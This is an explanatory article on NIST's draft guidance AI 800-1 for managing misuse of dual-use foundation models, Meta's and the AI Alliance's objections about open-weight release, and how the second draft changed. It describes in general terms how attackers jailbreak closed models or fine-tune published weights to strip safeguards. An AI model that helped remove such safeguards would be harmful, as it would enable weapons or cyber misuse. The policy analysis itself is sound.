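# Meta's criticism of the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse of open models

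## What the first draft asked of AI developers

NIST AI 800-1 is draft US government guidance on how companies that build powerful AI models can stop people from using them to do deliberate harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The US AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Meta, then the best-known US company releasing AI models for anyone to download, objected that the first draft did not suit developers who release models that way. The institute said it had revised the second draft to be more useful to those developers.

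### The institute and its mandate

NIST, part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, develops technical standards and measurement methods but has no power to regulate AI companies. Its work on misuse goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The same week, the department announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them.

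Section 4.1 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish, through NIST, guidelines to help developers run red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm they can get it to do (Federal Register, 2023). The section also called for guidelines on managing the safety and security of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request.

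A developer who ignored the guidelines broke no law, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* used the phrase "voluntary best practices". But section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report how those models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. While the order stood, the largest developers therefore had to report their test results, and NIST's guidance was to shape the tests. They did not have to follow NIST's advice on which risks to accept or how to release a model.

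### Open and closed release

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a website or an API, which other software uses to send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Fortune (2024) put OpenAI on the closed side of the industry's debate and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the open side. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages.

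The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, described what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. A hospital can use this to adapt the model to medical records, but an attacker can use it to remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, then share the altered copy. The developer can no longer see what users do, block them or take the model back. Mistral AI, a French company, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Users can also run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which helps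 keep the data confidential but makes misuse harder to catch.

Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by finding prompts that defeat them ("jailbreaking") or by using the paid fine-tuning APIs that some developers offer. According to NTIA, the company running the API can screen inputs and add safety examples to the fine-tuning data, but these defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

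### The seven objectives

The institute addressed the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), mainly to initial developers, the organisations that first train a model. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, not bias, accidents or false answers. It set seven objectives and suggested 21 practices for reaching them, each with detailed recommendations and a list of documents that a developer could share as evidence.

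1. *Anticipate potential misuse risk.* Before building a model, the developer lists the ways in which particular kinds of attacker might use it, estimates the damage, and forecasts the model's abilities from those of similar models.
2. *Establish plans for managing misuse risk.* The developer decides how much risk it would find unacceptable and plans the security and safeguards needed to stay below that level.
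3. *Manage the risks of model theft.* The developer protects the weights and other key assets from hackers and insiders.
4. *Measure misuse risk.* The developer tests for dangerous abilities and has red teams, preferably independent ones, try to get past the safeguards. The tests should cover what an attacker could do with the weights in hand.
5. *Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models.* The developer widens access only once the risk falls within the limit it set under the second objective.
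6. *Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.* The developer watches for misuse, plans its response, and makes it safe for employees and outside researchers to report problems.
7. *Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.* The developer publishes regular reports, opens its risk management to independent scrutiny and sends verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

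### Practices that assume control over access

Most of the draft guidance applies to any developer. The problems for open-weight developers are mostly in Objectives 3, 5 and 6 and in an appendix of example safeguards.

The institute defined model theft as "unauthorized access" to information that substantially helps someone recreate a model or its dangerous abilities. Downloading published weights is authorised, so an openly released model can no longer be stolen in this sense. Objective 3 seems to allow for this, since it calls for protection against theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk". A developer who plans to publish could read that as a partial exemption. It is only partial because the developer does not know whether publishing is acceptable until testing is over, and a thief who gets the weights before then takes that decision away. The accompanying advice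 was to "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft is within the organisation's limits.

Objective 5 treats publishing a model's weights as one form of deployment and doesn't rule it out, but it sets a harder test for open release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned developers that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it. It advised them to consider "a more limited deployment" where the risk called for one, and to leave a margin of safety for methods that attackers learn later. A closed developer can patch or withdraw its model if the margin proves too small, but an open-weight developer's initial margin has to be enough for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

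Objective 6 fits open models worst. Its first recommendation is to "monitor APIs, websites, and other distribution channels for misuse", followed by automated detection and regular checks that the detection works. The suggested responses to an incident include "restricting access to the model or strengthening safeguards". A company whose users run the model on their own computers can do none of this for those users. It can still ask the cloud services that host its model to watch for misuse and share what they find, as the institute also recommended. The remaining practices, such as paying outsiders who find flaws and promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, do not depend on who holds the weights.

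Appendix B groups the example safeguards under five headings. The last column below applies NTIA's account of publication to each of them.

| Safeguard in Appendix B | Example | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model's training | Remove dangerous data; train the model to refuse harmful requests | Travels with the model, though users can undo some of it by fine-tuning |
| Detect and block attempted misuse | Screen requests and answers; restrict offending users | Works only on services that someone hosts and monitors |
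| Limit access to the model's capabilities | Widen access gradually; roll back to an earlier version | Possible before publication, not after |
| Ensure the level of access to the weights is appropriate | Consider when to allow public download | The decision has been made |
| Stop development | Change the plan, or "not develop the model at all" | Too late for the published model |

Only the first row describes safeguards that an open-weight developer can build into the model before release. The institute included there training meant to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, which is what such a developer needs most. It also cautioned that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have evidence before relying on any of them.

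### What the first draft already conceded

The institute's draft made some allowances for open models. It qualified its advice on monitoring with "where possible". When a model's weights are widely available, it suggested that developers consider other ways to spot patterns of misuse, but it didn't name any. Where a developer cannot cut off access, it advised planning how known cases of misuse would "inform future development and deployment decisions". This is realistic, but it protects people only from misuse of later models, not of the one already in circulation.

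The draft also has general escape clauses. An individual practice "may not be appropriate for all contexts", and a developer may substitute another, but the institute suggested that the developer explain why the substitute would "match or exceed the efficacy" of the original. It is hard to see how an open-weight developer could show that reading public reports of misuse works as well as reading users' requests. Under Practice 2.1, developers should weigh benefits against risks when setting limits. The main argument for open release, that access to weights has benefits such as innovation and safety research, appears less prominently, in an endnote to Appendix B.

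The most important concession is in Practice 1.2, under which a developer assessing a threat should estimate how much the model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor", such as other models and digital tools. The risk a model adds beyond those existing resources is usually called marginal risk, a term the institute did not use in the first draft.

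The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what attackers could already do without it. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computer systems, and 20 succeed using the search engines, hacking tools and older models they already have. A developer then publishes the weights of a new model, all 1,000 attackers use it, and 30 succeed. The new model was involved in all 30 break-ins, but its marginal risk is 30 − 20 = 10 break-ins a year. If a rival's open-weight model had already raised the number to 29, the same release would add only one.

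The example can also separate the effect of the model from the effect of publishing its weights. If the developer had kept the weights private and screened requests, perhaps 24 attackers would have succeeded. The model itself would then account for four extra break-ins, and publishing its weights for another six. Practice 1.2 covers all ten. NTIA was writing about open release and left out risks that open and closed models pose equally, so it would count only six.

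The method can miss risk that builds up across releases. If ten developers in a row each publish a model that enables one more break-in, no single release looks serious, but together they enable ten. NTIA saw this danger and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### The NTIA report

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four days after the institute's draft, and commenters soon compared the two. The same executive order had asked NTIA what the government should do about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict them for the time being. It found that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare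 it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of acting later, including by limiting access to weights. Among other measures, it proposed tracking how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, since that is how long officials have to respond.

The two documents do not contradict each other, though their emphasis is very different. NTIA was advising the government on what to forbid, while the institute was advising companies on what to do voluntarily. A government can sensibly leave a practice legal and still ask companies to think hard before engaging in it. NTIA itself wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. But NTIA discussed at length what open models do for competition, research, privacy and cyber defence, while the institute's draft treats publication mostly as a loss of control.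 A company arguing that the draft undervalued openness could quote another agency of the same department.

### The two consultations

NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, and took comments until 9 September. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) asked the public five optional questions. The second asked how the guidance could better address the ways misuse risks differ depending on how a developer releases a model, so the institute was inviting the objection Meta later made.

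More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded to the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute published the second draft on 15 January 2025 and set 15 March as the deadline for comments. On 20 January, Executive Order 14148 revoked the order behind the guidance, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) said the center would remain within the agency and serve as industry's main contact in government for testing AI systems.

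## Meta's case that the guidance did not fit open models

It is unconfirmed whether Meta sent the institute its own comment on the first draft. No text or press report of one has come to light. NIST lists filings from Meta dated 2 February and 31 May 2024, but both belong to earlier consultations. Commenters could email the institute, so a letter may exist but be hard to find. The public evidence therefore doesn't show which practices Meta criticized, what changes it wanted, or even that it objected to this draft in its own name.

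Two other documents address many of the same issues. In March 2024, four months before the draft came out, Meta answered NTIA's questions about open-weight models in general. In September 2024, the AI Alliance commented on the draft itself. The Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that Meta founded with IBM, and it had more than 80 members by March 2024. The Alliance wrote that its comment was not intended to reflect the views of any particular member, so its requests can't be attributed to Meta.

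Meta had a commercial interest in the outcome. It used its own models in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and drew on outside developers' bug reports to improve later versions. Meta (2024) counted over 1.2 million downloads of its Llama 3 models within a week of their release, and more than 600 modified versions.

### Release decisions without common tests

Meta told NTIA that developers should decide case by case whether to publish a model, weighing risks and business needs, and it gave examples of models it had held back. It published only a demo and a research paper for Audiobox, an audio model, because people could use such tools to impersonate someone's voice. It gave the first Llama model to researchers before releasing a successor more widely. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2, and Meta also tested whether the model could help someone produce weapons.

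Most of this fits well with the first draft, which recommended red-teaming, staged access and a release decision based on the results. Meta also said it would restrict staff access to the weights of its most advanced unreleased models until it had finished assessing them, which is roughly what the draft recommends in Objective 3 for a developer who plans to publish. Meta's licence also prohibits harmful uses, and its Llama Guard tool filters requests and answers, but these measures do less against deliberate misuse because an attacker can ignore the licence and leave out the filter.

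Meta wanted NIST to provide a common way to make these decisions. It asked for standard threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and how, and for standard evaluations with thresholds. The results would guide "how and whether" Meta released certain models. But Meta thought it was too early to require particular benchmarks while researchers still disagreed about how to measure many of the risks, because the chosen tests might be unreliable and would soon be out of date.

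The institute met only the second half of that request a few months later. It required no benchmark, but under Practices 1.1 and 2.1 it left each developer to write its own threat profiles and set its own limits. Two companies could both follow the guidance, run the same tests on equally dangerous models, and still make opposite decisions about whether to publish them.

The AI Alliance made a sharper version of this complaint by comparing two sections of the draft. Section 3 listed seven unsolved problems, including the lack of good techniques for judging whether safeguards work under real-world conditions. Section 4 recommended practices that seem to depend on solving them. Practice 5.2, for example, called for "reliable evidence" that a safeguard works before a developer relies on it. The Alliance asked NIST to recommend research into the missing methods instead of expecting developers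 to apply them.

This is one of the Alliance's better points, though it doesn't make the draft incoherent. A developer that cannot show that a safeguard works can choose not to rely on it, and Practice 5.3 then gives the options of delaying, narrowing or cancelling the release. But these options burden an open-weight developer more, since it cannot correct a mistake after release. Research alone wouldn't remove the problem, because companies would keep releasing models while they waited for the results.

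Another of the Alliance's complaints, that the institute gave no guidance on developing or prioritising threat profiles, is overstated. Under Practice 1.1, each profile names a dangerous ability, an attacker and a task. Under Practice 1.2, the developer estimates the damage and how often attackers might try, and these estimates are a reasonable basis for ranking threats.

### Who is responsible after release

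The Alliance objected first to the draft's focus on initial developers. A business that builds on someone else's model chooses the model, adapts it with its own data, tests the result and monitors it in use. Each step can add or reduce risks. The Alliance gave the example of summarising text, which is harmless for a restaurant's lunch menu but much more serious for reports of terrorist threats. The initial developer cannot foresee every such use. The Alliance therefore asked NIST either to write guidance for the whole supply chain or to limit this guidance to risks that initial developers are uniquely placed to reduce. Otherwise, it warned, initial developers would have to "micromanage" other companies' products.

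Meta had earlier taken a similar position with NTIA. It distinguished model providers, downstream developers, deployers and end users, and wanted a clear division of responsibilities among them.

The objection to the scope is fair. The institute acknowledged that other parties matter but said they were "not the focus", and it gave them no separate set of practices. A company that hosts an open-weight model can often see its customers' requests when the initial developer cannot, so it is odd to address the advice on monitoring mainly to the developer. The charge of micromanagement is weaker, because developers could follow Practices 6.1 and 7.1 without managing other companies. Practice 6.1 has them *request* monitoring by hosting services, and Practice 7.1 has them publish safety steps for companies building on the model.

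The restaurant example also leaves out the hardest case, because it concerns honest users whose work has different stakes and the draft is about people who intend harm. Someone who downloads a model, trains away its refusals and runs it at home is the downstream developer, the deployer and the user. There is no responsible company between that person and the initial developer, whose last chance to affect the outcome was the decision to publish the model.

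The AI Alliance had a stronger case on Objectives 5 and 6. It argued that withdrawing access, monitoring use and moderating a model's behaviour after release conflict with open models, whose value comes partly from the absence of central control. It asked NIST to assign such tasks to whoever could carry them out. The draft's exceptions for open models addressed only part of this objection.

### Marginal risk

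Meta asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk compared with both existing technology and closed models. Its example for existing technology was phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malware. A language model can write such emails in bulk, but criminals already wrote them without one, and the harm comes only when someone acts on the message. Meta concluded that stronger login security would help more than restricting access to models.

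The example favours Meta because writing the email was never the difficult part of the crime. The reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that most would-be attackers can't carry out for lack of expertise, which a model might supply. Marginal risk is still the right measure for those attacks, but it could be high.

In its comment on the draft, the AI Alliance criticized Practice 5.2, saying the institute "mandates" safeguards without properly considering marginal risk or weighing benefits. It asked NIST to adopt the standard NTIA had used.

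The institute had already met most of this objection:

- Practice 5.2 calls for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk", and like the rest of the guidance it is voluntary.
- Practice 1.2, besides comparing the model with an attacker's other tools, has developers consider outside defences that would stop the harm however cheap or easy the model makes the attack, which is Meta's phishing argument in general form.
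- Practice 2.1 has them weigh benefits when they set their limits.

Practice 5.1 even allows a comparison between open and closed release, because developers assess each proposed deployment separately. A company could estimate the misuse it expects from an API and from published weights, then calculate the difference. The Alliance could reasonably have asked the institute to state this explicitly.

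### Whether closed models are safer

In its submission to NTIA, Meta argued that open models not only add little risk but are often the safer choice, and that keeping weights secret creates "an illusion of security". Meta said that hackers, insiders or accidents can release a closed model's weights, and that only the developer then knows enough about the model to limit the damage. It pointed to the arrest that month of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google.

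Meta's other reason was that many more people can examine an open model for flaws. With a closed model, the company's own staff have to find them, because an attacker who discovers one is unlikely to report it. Researchers who tested Meta's BlenderBot 2, an early chatbot, found ways to trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. Meta therefore concluded that policy should focus on deploying every model responsibly, not on whether the developer publishes the weights.

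The U.S. AI Safety Institute agreed about theft, noting that limiting access to weights works only if the developer can prevent them from being stolen. But a closed model that might be stolen is still less exposed than an open one. If attackers have a one in ten chance of stealing a closed model's weights, publishing the weights raises their chance of getting them to 100%. Outside scrutiny would have to prevent enough harm to offset this increase in access. Meta gave examples of scrutiny helping but did not estimate how much it helps.

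BlenderBot also shows where the comparison with open-source software fails, because the researchers' findings improved the next model rather than the one already released. Meta acknowledged that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches as a software company can, and that determined, well-resourced people could defeat every method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It said this was why it concentrated on assessing and reducing risks before release. Meta's account of the technology therefore supports the institute's advice to leave a margin of safety.

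### The economic and national security argument

Meta told NTIA that the most severe risk in this area was that the United States might restrict open models while other countries promoted them. It argued that developers around the world build on the models they can obtain and adapt, so if American companies could not supply them, foreign companies would. As examples of foreign models, Meta named Alibaba's Qwen from China and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. In Meta's view, the United States would then lose economic growth and influence over technical standards, and the models that became standard might reflect the values and laws of other governments.

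Meta cited two precedents. The US government had limited exports of encryption in early web browsers and later reversed many of the restrictions. Unclear US rules on dealing with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had discouraged US firms from helping to write 5G standards. Meta also said that open models have domestic benefits, because small companies can build on models they could never afford to train and government agencies can run the models on their own computers for classified work.

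This argument is much weaker against the first draft than against a ban, because the draft restricted nobody. An American company that thought the guidance would let Alibaba take over the market could decline to follow it. Voluntary guidance could still do harm if customers or later lawmakers treated it as the standard, but that harm would be slower and less certain than the one Meta described to NTIA.

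The AI Alliance adapted the argument to voluntary guidance. It warned that dwelling on risks would deter responsible developers while less careful ones pressed ahead, and it asked NIST for a more balanced account of risks and benefits. It was right about the emphasis, but its evidence was less convincing. The Alliance cited a forecast that AI as a whole could add $10 trillion to global GDP, but if critics have to count only the risk that open release adds, the same standard should apply to the benefits its supporters claim.

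### The Alliance's changes to each objective

The Alliance ended its comment with suggestions for all seven objectives. Several repeat advice that the institute had already given.

| Objective | What the AI Alliance suggested | What the first draft already contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | NIST should name the risk areas that matter most | A short list of known risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse images |
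| 2. Plan | Use adaptive, collaborative plans; let developers focus on the risks they can best reduce | Limits that developers revise over time, but little on sharing the work |
| 3. Prevent theft | Call for confidentiality only for proprietary models, and only where theft is a significant risk | Protection only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk" |
| 4. Measure risk | Provide a framework for measuring misuse | Advice on testing and red-teaming, but no standard tests |
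| 5. Manage risk before release | Recommend red-teaming, safety fine-tuning, user guides and safety tools | All of these in some form, except ready-made safety tools |
| 6. Respond after release | Collect feedback on harmful outputs, pay for reports of flaws and commit to fixing problems | Bounties and a policy for reporting flaws, but no general channel for feedback on outputs |
| 7. Be transparent | Allow different methods for different models | Freedom to substitute other practices, with an explanation |

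The proposed change to Objective 3 goes too far, since it would exempt any model its developer intended to release. Meta had promised NTIA more than that for its own most advanced models.

For Objective 6, the AI Alliance proposed measures that an open-weight developer can carry out, such as feedback forms and bounties. But these bring in reports from people who want the model to be safer, and reveal little about someone who is misusing it in private. Under Objective 7, the Alliance acknowledged that misuse of open models is hard to track, and that developers might have to look for it in news reports and on social media.

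## What the second draft changed and what it kept

When the institute published the second draft in January 2025, NIST said the revisions supported the guidelines' "proportional application to and usefulness for open model developers". It said the institute had also stressed marginal risk throughout, written advice for other companies in the supply chain, and added appendices on testing methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. The second draft mostly matches this description. But several changes only rename material from the first draft or make it more prominent, and in a few places the advice on open models became less specific.

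### Marginal risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft included comparing a model with an attacker's other tools as one step in assessing a threat. In the second draft, the institute limited the whole document to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which it called marginal risk. The guidance therefore no longer covers harm that attackers could do equally well without the model.

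The cyber appendix shows how a developer might calculate marginal risk. Suppose one task takes 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation, and a new model automates that task completely. Each operation now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If the attacks previously did $100 million of damage a year, they would now do $125 million, and the model's marginal risk is the extra $25 million. The institute warned that real effects are more complicated, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

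The biological appendix reduces the work for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. They need detailed threat profiles mainly when a model may extend what attackers can do. Otherwise they can compare their model with a well-studied one. If theirs does much worse than that model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, they might conclude that its risk is manageable without paying for a laboratory study.

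The institute did not adopt NTIA's narrower comparison between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private, so it would still count all ten extra break-ins in the earlier hospital example. The AI Alliance had asked for NTIA's standard, but the institute adopted only the term.

### Theft and risk limits

The second draft renamed Objective 3 from "Manage the risks of model theft" to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". The definition of unauthorised access is almost the same as the old definition of theft, and the first draft already recommended protection only where necessary. More importantly, developers now start by assessing whether unauthorised access would "pose or significantly increase misuse risk". The institute also dropped a practice that had developers compare the predicted risk with their own limits before building a more capable model.

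A new footnote separates unauthorised access from unauthorised use, such as jailbreaking a model or breaking its terms of service. Someone who downloads published weights and ignores the licence has misused access that the developer granted, so better security at the developer would not have prevented the misuse.

The change to Objective 2 is larger. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers define "a risk threshold for each identified threat profile". In the second, it recommended that they match each dangerous ability they expect with the safeguards it requires. A developer that expects its model to find software flaws, for example, would list the safeguards needed and explain why they are enough. The institute still mentions an organisation's "risk tolerances", but no longer asks for a separate threshold for each threat.

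This doesn't obviously help open-weight developers. Developers can stay below a limit on risk in any way that works, but a list of safeguards puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage because they have fewer measures to list and have to show that those few are sufficient.

The second draft also gives less attention to a model's benefits, although the AI Alliance had asked for more. In the first draft, developers were to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when they set their limits. In the second, they are to weigh the costs and benefits of the *safeguards*, and the benefits of the model itself appear only in a parenthesis. An open-weight developer could still count lost research and innovation as a cost of withholding the weights.

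### Other companies and monitoring

A new Section 3 gives advice to eight kinds of other actor:

- cloud companies and other providers of computing power
- platforms that host models
- companies that adapt models or build applications on them
- app stores and other distribution platforms
- outside evaluators and auditors
- academics and independent researchers
- government agencies
- users and the public

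The second draft partly answers the Alliance's objection that the first neglected everyone except the initial developer. Hosting platforms, for instance, can set terms of service against misuse, watch for violations and report them. But each group gets only a paragraph, which usually points back to objectives the institute wrote for initial developers. These developers remain the main audience because, in the institute's view, they know most about the model and control how it first becomes available.

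Objective 6 now calls for a monitoring plan that accounts for "differences in deployment strategies". The institute deleted the first draft's vague advice on monitoring models that people run independently and instead suggested working with cloud providers, content platforms, researchers and law enforcement to track real incidents. The new advice is more useful to an open-weight developer because it identifies where to look, though this passage no longer mentions widely available weights.

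The most specific new advice is in Appendix B. Developers who have published a model's weights should keep a channel for reporting misuse and work with hosting platforms against "distributions that are intended to increase misuse". An example would be a copy that someone has retrained to answer every dangerous request and uploaded for others. A platform can take such a copy down, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

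Appendix B also adds a category of protections outside the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used and whoever holds the weights. This approach fits open models better than most of the other safeguards, and it is close to Meta's argument about phishing.

The biological appendix fits open models less well. It covers the risks that worried the U.S. AI Safety Institute most, but its advice still largely assumes a closed model. The institute wrote that "basic API restrictions and user verification systems" can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers. It described tiers of access, in which users might prove their identity to use some abilities and their membership of a research institution to use more dangerous ones. Nobody can enforce such tiers on a downloaded model. The institute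 also warned that attackers who steal a model's weights could retrain it on the dangerous data its developer left out, but it didn't add that anyone could do this with published weights.

### Release and stopping development

The institute kept its main cautions about publishing weights. It still warned that options to undo a release are "severely limited", suggested a margin of safety, and advised red teams to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the weights. It also added an entry to Appendix B, "Release the model in stages", which recommends that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to understand its effects before anyone can download it.

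Elsewhere the wording became milder:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer needs before relying on a safeguard | "reliable evidence" | "evidence" |
| What to consider if a release is too risky | "modified, delayed, or canceled" | "modified or delayed" |
| Example of a response to misuse | "restricting access to the model or strengthening safeguards" | "strengthening safeguards or implementing new ones" |
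| Level of risk at which to withdraw a model | "significant misuse risk" | "sufficiently extreme misuse risk" |
| Last resort during development | "not develop the model at all" | "delaying the development of the model" |

The change in the last row leaves the second draft slightly inconsistent. In the heading above this advice, the institute still told developers to stop developing a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the strongest measure it listed under that heading was now a delay. A delay can last indefinitely, so the practical difference may be small, but the institute no longer said plainly that some models might not be worth building. Removing "canceled" matters less for open release, because a developer can still modify its plan by keeping the weights private and offering an API.

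Two other additions make the guidance more flexible. The institute acknowledged that developers may implement the practices differently depending on their size and resources. It also added a footnote saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that the practices may then serve mainly to make progress towards them. The footnote addresses the AI Alliance's complaint that the first draft recommended methods that did not yet exist, but it also gives developers an easy explanation for falling short.

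### Llama 3.1 405B under both drafts

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, three days before the first draft came out. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 computing operations to train the model, 38% of the amount that triggered the executive order's reporting duty. Meta called it the "first frontier-level open source AI model". Although Meta could not have followed the guidance, the model is a good test of how much the revisions would have changed.

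Under Objective 3 of the first draft, Meta would have estimated the risk of theft before training the model and protected the weights as far as necessary. Under the second draft, it would first have used forecasts based on similar models to judge whether a leak would add much risk. If the forecasts suggested it would not, Meta could have justified lighter security. If they were uncertain, it would have had good reason to guard the weights until testing was over, as it had told NTIA it did with its most advanced models. Under either draft, this protection would no longer have mattered once Meta published the weights.

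In the first draft, Objective 5 would have had Meta set a limit for each threat, estimate the risk of publishing the weights, and publish them only if the risk was within its limits. Under the second, Meta would have chosen safeguards for each dangerous ability, tested them, and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would also have considered running the model as a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights. Hosting would have shown how people tried to misuse the model through an interface, but not what they could do after removing its safeguards, so Meta would still have needed to fine-tune the model as an attacker might and test the result.

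Under either draft, Meta could have argued that Llama 3.1 added little risk because attackers could already use closed models of similar ability. But attackers can't use a closed model as freely as a downloaded one, so earlier open-weight models are a closer comparison. If Llama 3.1 really was the first open-weight model at the frontier, it gave attackers something they did not have before. The second draft lists "existing models" among the alternatives to consider, but doesn't explain how to count closed models that their developers monitor. Meta could have reached a high or a low estimate of marginal risk depending on how it counted them.

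**Objective 6.** Once Meta released a model, the first draft would have had it monitor any services it ran, ask its distribution partners to do the same, and look for other signs of misuse. The second draft adds a reporting channel and cooperation with hosting platforms against harmful copies. These are improvements, but neither draft offers a way to see what someone does with the model in private.

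The 405B model's size makes private use harder. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so many users would have to rent machines from a cloud company. The second draft's section on those companies covers protecting weights from intruders but doesn't recommend watching for customers who misuse a model on rented machines. Objective 6 does recommend that developers work with cloud providers on tracking incidents.

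### How much influence Meta had

The public record doesn't show how much Meta influenced these changes. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, says NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The changes do overlap with those recommendations, particularly on marginal risk and the role of other companies.

But many others wanted similar changes. Mozilla (2024) hoped for guidance that would suit open-source projects and universities as well as large companies, and SIIA, a software trade association, objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. NTIA had already built its report around marginal risk. The Center for AI Policy favoured stricter rules for AI developers, yet its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback.

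At least one major change went against what Meta had asked for. Meta had told NTIA that it wanted standard tests with thresholds, but the institute removed even the thresholds that each developer would have set for itself. It seems safe to infer only that Meta's arguments, made partly through the Alliance, added to a demand that many groups shared.

It is also unclear whether Meta commented on the second draft. NIST promised in its *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) to post all relevant comments online under docket number NIST-2025-0001. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) and a submission by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) are public, but no comment from Meta has been found.

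### What became of the guidance

The revocation of Executive Order 14110, five days after the second draft appeared, removed the guidance's main mandate and ended the duty to report red-team results, but the consultation continued. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act as grounds for its work, along with an October 2024 presidential memorandum that required it to issue guidance on managing the risks of dual-use models.

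No final version seems to have followed. In March 2026, NIST's page still presented the second draft as the latest. An update that month to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the guidance as an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may be changing its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but some had not done so by December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's page for the center uses "CAISI" in its news items and "CAISSI" in the title of its research blog.

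The center's newer guidance is mostly about measurement. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated tests of language models. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems after deployment. Both subjects matter for open models, but neither document replaces the unfinished advice on when to publish a model's weights.

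The center tests open-weight models itself. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It has also looked for companies that could host such models for its national security tests, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. When the center assesses a model that is already public, it can tell officials what attackers may now be able to do, but it can no longer influence the release.

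In August 2026, a separate White House plan for voluntary government review of advanced models initially exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering American open-weight models and added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models in cybersecurity testing before release.

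An exemption would leave a growing gap if open models keep pace with closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. With that lag, an ability that reviewers found in a closed model could appear within a year in an open model that anyone can download.

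## Where Meta and its critics disagree

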